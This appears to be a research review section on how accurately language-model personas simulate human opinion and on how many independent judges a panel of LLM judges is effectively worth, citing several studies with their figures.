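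Detail can also make simulations more accurate. Park and colleagues' interviews did so, despite being much longer than these biographies, because the details came from real people. Kang and colleagues found that longer model-written life stories can help too, but they used a base model to write the stories and matched them to real respondents' demographics. A useful experiment would compare real and invented biographies of the same length for the same people.

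### What could remove each cause

Better prompts can remove the skew that invented personas introduce by using real attributes and leaving the rest blank. They can also reduce misportrayal, for example by using names instead of labels where a name conveys the identity. Asking the model for probabilities recovers much of the lost disagreement, but prompting can't show which individuals disagree.

Making simulated groups less uniform requires more data about each person. In Park and colleagues' study, adding interviews and survey answers recovered more than half of the spread that was missing with demographics alone. More representative demographics are not enough. When Jang and colleagues gave GPT-4o personas with the attributes of each question's actual respondents, its error was 0.48, no better than with a general set of personas.

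The most direct way to fix probabilities that are too sharp is to train the model differently, and survey data can also correct how it represents particular groups. Models differ in how much correction they need. In most of the tuned models that Ziaei tested, the spread ratio was 0.20 to 0.43 lower outside the West, but in Qwen 3.5 9B the difference was at most 0.08.

Researchers can narrow down the cause by asking the same persona the same question many times. If the answer never changes but real people who fit the description disagree, the model's probabilities are too concentrated on one answer. If the answers vary realistically but the group's average is wrong, the problem is more likely to be the persona or what the model has learned about the group.

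## Does a panel of simulated judges bring independent opinions?

Sometimes there is no human group to compare a simulation with. A company may want a wide range of views on what could go wrong with a product that nobody has used yet, or a developer may want to assess thousands of chatbot replies more reliably than a single judge could. Both can assemble a panel of simulated judges, often by giving one model a different persona in each prompt. A panel can cheaply widen the range of views, but it improves verdicts much less than one would expect from its size, because the judges tend to make the same mistakes.

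### How many judges a panel is worth

Averaging several judges helps because their errors partly cancel out. Suppose each of n judges has errors with variance σ², and the errors of any two judges have a correlation of r. The variance of the average error is then

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n.

For m judges with independent errors, it would be σ²/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the effective number of judges:

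n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

Twenty personas with a correlation of 0.6 are equivalent to 20 / (1 + 19 × 0.6), or about 1.6, independent judges. Doubling the panel to 40 adds only 0.03, and no panel with this correlation can exceed 1/0.6, or about 1.67.

The 0.6 is an illustration, but a high correlation is likely when every persona runs on the same model, because they all share its defaults and gaps in knowledge. *SynthAVE* (2026), which uses 21 model judges to check product labels for online shops, reports an average correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between families. The 21 judges were equivalent to about 2.6 independent ones, although the panel still outperformed each of its members.

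The formula uses the correlation between the judges' errors, not their answers, because two excellent judges agree on most items by being right. Calculating this correlation requires some reference labels. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) found that about 200 labeled items gave a stable estimate. The formula also leaves out any constant bias the judges share, which averaging can't remove.

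The effective number of independent judges describes the judges' verdicts taken together. Judges who make the same mistakes might still raise different points when they answer an open question, so the variety of their answers needs a separate test.

### Personas, conversations and the range of opinions

Developers often add richer personas and more elaborate conversations at the same time, which makes it hard to tell which of them increases variety. Yao (2026), in *More Is Not More*, varied the two separately. Seven models from seven companies answered 100 open questions that people had put to a chatbot, such as why some men are uncomfortable with assertive women. Apart from a condition with no persona, the models answered as the same 20 invented Americans, described at four levels of detail. This is how the prompts described one of them:

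| Level | Description |
|---|---|
| None | A helpful assistant |
| Role | An elementary school teacher |
| Basic | Adds her name, age (34), race, gender and city |
| Mid | Adds education, income, family, religion and politics (about 60 words in total) |
| Pro | Adds a life story of about 150 words |

Yao combined each level with three forms of interaction. In the first, each persona answered once. In the second, which resembles an interview, each persona answered and then twice received the same neutral follow-up question about what else it thought. In the third, five personas held a three-round discussion and could read one another's replies.

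To compare such different formats, Yao had a language model extract each opinion from the answers and leave out facts, advice and remarks such as "I agree with your point". Software then converted each opinion into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Yao measured variety mainly by the average distance between pairs of opinions, but also grouped similar opinions into categories and counted the categories, using equal numbers of opinions from each condition.

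A one-sentence occupation gave most of the total gain in variety on most models. On every model, it increased the average distance on roughly 81 or more of the 100 questions. Adding a name and demographics didn't reliably help, and on three models it reduced variety on 80 to 86 of the questions. Going from Basic to Mid changed almost nothing, while the life story added a modest gain. In a small blind comparison, human readers also called the Role answer broader more often than the Basic one (38 against 29 percent of judgments), but this difference could easily be due to chance.

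Yao also tried four simple alternatives without personas. Raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1.0, asking the model to consider diverse perspectives, and listing demographic traits that vary among people all had negligible effects. Assigning a personality, such as "skeptical" or "analytical", to each call produced about 37 percent of the gain from assigning an occupation.

The next table shows how much the full personas increased variety over no persona in each form of interaction.

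| Interaction | Answers per question | Increase in average distance (%) | Increase in opinion categories (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single answers | 20 | 13.6 | 46 |
| Interviews | 60 | 11.5 | 82 |
| Group discussions | 15 | 11.9 | 15 |

In interviews, each persona could develop its own line of thought, but in discussions the personas converged and most of the extra categories disappeared. Yao had not told them to seek agreement, so being able to read one another's replies was apparently enough to make them converge. Telling them to disagree didn't increase the average distance compared with the neutral prompt.

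Interviews and discussions also produced different opinions. On average, 79 percent of the opinion categories from one format had no close match in the other, compared with about 30 percent when Yao split the single answers without personas into two random halves. Yao therefore recommends running both formats and merging the results. This is sensible, but 30 percent is probably too low a baseline, because answers without personas are more alike. When Yao randomly divided the 20 personas into groups of five and kept the format the same, 59 to 82 percent of one group's categories were missing from another's. Running a second group of personas might therefore add about as much as changing the format.

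The experiment measures coverage, the range of opinions that appear, and doesn't compare them with a human distribution. An implausible opinion counts as much as a common one. The distance between opinions may also reflect their subject more than their stance. A teacher who favors a policy for its effect on schools and a farmer who favors it for its effect on crops could look more different than two people who disagree about schools. This might partly explain why specifying an occupation works so well.

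### Generating personas to cover a range

Yao wrote the 20 personas in advance. In *Persona Generators*, Paglieri, Cross and colleagues (2026) instead developed programs that create a new set for any situation. They argue that a simulation used to look for problems should include rare views, even if this overrepresents them.

A generator receives a description of the situation and two or three dimensions on which people might differ, such as budget and diet. It places each persona somewhere on those dimensions, then has a language model write a fuller description. To find good generators, Paglieri and colleagues ran 500 rounds of AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and keeps the versions that score best. Each generator created 25 personas, who answered a questionnaire. The researchers scored the spread of the answers on six measures, including how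 much of the possible range they covered and how large the biggest gap was. Many of the best generators spread the personas evenly over the dimensions instead of letting the language model place them, because language models tend to cluster personas around agreeable, typical people.

The researchers then compared 100 personas from each of several sources with 1,000 people's answers to a personality questionnaire. The last column shows the KL divergence from the human distribution, where lower values mean a closer match.

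| Source of personas | Within the human range (%) | Human range covered (%) | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolved generator | 98 | 62.9 | 0.99 |
| Generator rewritten once by Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 | 54.1 | 2.16 |
| Dataset based on US demographics | 100 | 51.5 | 3.00 |
| Generator that writes childhood memories | 100 | 44.0 | 3.73 |
| Names only | 100 | 28.1 | 5.03 |

A separate sample of people covered 91.1 percent. The evolved generator therefore reached more of the human range without producing many impossible people, and its distribution was also the most realistic. But this result comes from one personality questionnaire, which was among the four examples the researchers used to produce the training questionnaires. A user can resample a population with full coverage to match any target distribution, as the researchers argue, but needs human data to know how much weight to give each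 persona.

In a test closer to the company's problem, simulated customers reacted to a food-delivery service and a relocation assistant. The evolved personas raised 77 and 79 percent of the problems found by any method, compared with 74 percent in both cases for the generator rewritten by Claude. Their complaints included a lack of space in shared fridges and visa dates that clashed with school enrollment. All the problems came from simulated customers, so the percentages don't indicate how many problems real customers would have. The test also couldn't compare the panel with its best single judge, because the personas weren't trying to reach a joint verdict.

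### Panels of personas on one model

Adding personas to a panel does not always improve its verdicts. Fröhling, Demartini and Assenmacher (2024), in *Personas with Attitudes*, had two 7-billion-parameter models label 571 social media posts as toxic or not, using 1,000 one-line personas. They compared the labels with the majority view of six human raters per post. Personas made the labels more varied, and the same persona shifted them consistently across repeated runs. But enlarging the panels from one persona to 100 brought the majority vote no closer to the human one. It fluctuated at first, then settled after about 25 personas with one model and 50 with the other.

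*Beyond a Single Judge* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports a much better result from using personas to rate 7,000 screenshots of AI-generated interfaces. Each persona had a personality, a background and a set of earlier answers about what it wants from an interface. Five personas rated each screenshot from 1 to 5, read one another's reasons and revised their ratings. The method then averaged the ratings, giving more weight to personas with relevant expertise. The study compared the results with the average rating from five people per screenshot, and used Claude Opus 4.6 for every method.

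| Method | Correlation with people | Average error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| One rating, no persona | 0.716 | 0.435 |
| Average of five differently worded prompts | 0.789 | 0.277 |
| Panel of five personas | 0.922 | 0.110 |

The panel clearly beat a single judge, and averaging several prompts explains only about a third of the gain in correlation. However, the comparison changes the personas, their earlier answers, the discussion and the weighting at once, so we can't tell which of them helped. The effective number of judges could also be low. The single judge's ratings were off by almost half a point, and much of that error could have been a bias that better prompts corrected, even if the five personas weren't independent.

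Combining several prompts for the same persona can also help. In *Robust Persona-Aware Toxicity Detection with Prompt Optimization and Learned Ensembling*, Atil, Passonneau and Mehrabi (2026) predicted how eight groups defined by race and gender would label offensive posts. For each group, a model answered yes or no to four prompts: one with no persona, one with a simple persona, one with an automatically improved persona and one with a value profile. A small classifier then learned from human labels how to combine the four answers.

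Each method was scored against the labels of real raters from each group. Across 64 combinations of model and group, the classifier was significantly better than each single prompt in 44 to 58 cases and significantly worse in at most one. A vote weighted by each prompt's accuracy was less reliable, beating the value profile in 25 cases and losing to it in 10. Four yes-or-no answers can form only 16 patterns, so the classifier mainly learns which patterns go with texts that a group tends to find offensive. The classifier is useful to anyone who has labels from the group, but it can't help when no such group exists.

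### Panels of different models

Using different models as judges should make their errors less correlated. Kohli tested this with nine judges from seven model families on three tasks. In two, the judge decides whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. In the third, it picks the better of two explanations. Each item had labels from 100 people, and the majority label counted as correct.

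| | Sentences, set 1 | Sentences, set 2 | Explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective number of judges | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 |
| Panel accuracy (%) | 72.0 | 77.7 | 88.7 |
| Best single judge (%) | 71.8 | 84.2 | 91.2 |
| Predicted accuracy with independent errors (%) | 94.0 | 91.7 | 96.3 |

The panel never meaningfully beat its best member. Changing the wording or raising the temperature left the effective number of independent judges almost unchanged, and having the models reason before answering reduced it from 2.18 to 1.94. Judges from the same model family were only slightly more correlated than judges from different families, so using models from several companies isn't enough to make a panel independent. People's errors are also correlated, because some items are hard for everyone, but ten human labels were still equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent ones.

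A panel can still be a reasonable choice for someone without human labels, which are needed to identify the best judge. The average judge was only 67.5 percent accurate on the first set of sentences, and using the panel would be better than picking one of its members at random.

Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, extended the test to 32 models and measured how well their votes reproduced the full distribution of human labels. If people split 60, 30 and 10 percent over three labels, the expected squared error of one randomly chosen person's label is 1 − (0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1²), or 0.54. The expected error for the combined votes of three people is a third of that, or 0.18, so a panel with an error of 0.18 is as accurate as three people. By this measure, the 32 models were as accurate as 2.3 to 3.8 people, depending on the task. Adding more models of the same kind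 would raise the figure to 4.0 at most.

Choosing judges for their differences works better than adding more judges. Li and colleagues started with panels of the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced up to two of them with less accurate judges that made different errors. This raised accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points and brought the votes closer to the human distribution. They used human labels to choose the replacements, and compared the new panels with the original ones rather than with the best single judge.

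Two studies did find that a panel outperformed its best member, but they used different measures. One of them, *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues, 2025), combined ten judges that each rated one quality of a chatbot reply, such as truthfulness or clarity. The combination explained 58 percent of the variance in preferences, compared with 35 percent for the best single judge. But the preferences came from 14 simulated personas, and a judge that considers only one quality is a weak baseline.

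*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured consistency, for example whether a judge prefers the same reply after the two replies swap places. Panels of three different models were 2 to 15 percent more consistent than their best member. But a judge can be consistently wrong, and consistency is an odd goal for a panel that should represent disagreement. The paper also reports inconsistent human judgments, but different people judged the two orders, so some of this inconsistency is ordinary disagreement between people.

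### Discussion and debate

Feng and colleagues also tested debates, in which one model played a critic, a psychologist and a scientist who argued before judging. Debate made a 4-billion-parameter model's judgments much less consistent, raising inconsistency on easy comparisons by 158 percent. With a 30-billion-parameter model, inconsistency rose by 45 percent on easy comparisons but fell by 20 percent on hard ones. Changing the roles, the number of rounds or the order of speaking didn't solve the problem. These tests didn't compare the model's judgments with human judgments either.

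Wu and colleagues' personas converged only partially when they discussed interfaces. The instructions made some personas easier to persuade than others, and required them to consider only arguments related to their own concerns. Rules like these may preserve more disagreement than an open discussion does. But a discussion still lowers the effective number of judges whenever they adopt one another's mistakes. It is therefore worth saving the answer each persona gives before reading the others, and using the discussion to look for further arguments.

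### Split panels and human disagreement

When a panel splits, people are somewhat more likely to disagree too. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that disagreement among 13 models was concentrated in texts that also divided human coders. In Kohli's test, however, the correlation between how evenly the panel split and how evenly people split was only 0.30. A split can also come from the wording of the prompts or from one weak model.

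Unanimity is also weaker evidence than it looks. Kohli's nine judges all agreed on 319 of 1,000 items, and they were wrong on 9.1 percent of these. If their errors had been independent, they would have been wrong on about 0.02 percent. When all the judges share a blind spot, a view that many people hold may be missing from the panel.

The size of a split is even harder to interpret. If 12 of 20 personas approve of a product, that doesn't mean about 60 percent of customers would. The proportion depends on which personas the researcher included, and a generator that deliberately spreads them over the whole range makes rare views look common. A split also doesn't reveal who disagrees. Wu and colleagues' simulated users differed most over how much control an interface gave them, but a close match with people's average ratings doesn't confirm that real users divide the same way.

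Which people the panel is supposed to represent also matters. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, compared one model's ratings of 1,600 summaries with those of two human panels. The correlations were 0.43 to 0.61 with three experts, but only 0.03 to 0.07 with five crowdworkers. The crowdworkers' combined ratings were reliable, so they weren't answering at random, and the experts' ratings predicted theirs no better than the model's did. A panel of models could therefore agree closely with experts and still miss what ordinary readers think.

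Disagreement among the simulated judges is most useful for deciding which items people should review first. Unanimous panels are sometimes wrong too, so the same people should also review a random sample of the items on which the judges agreed.
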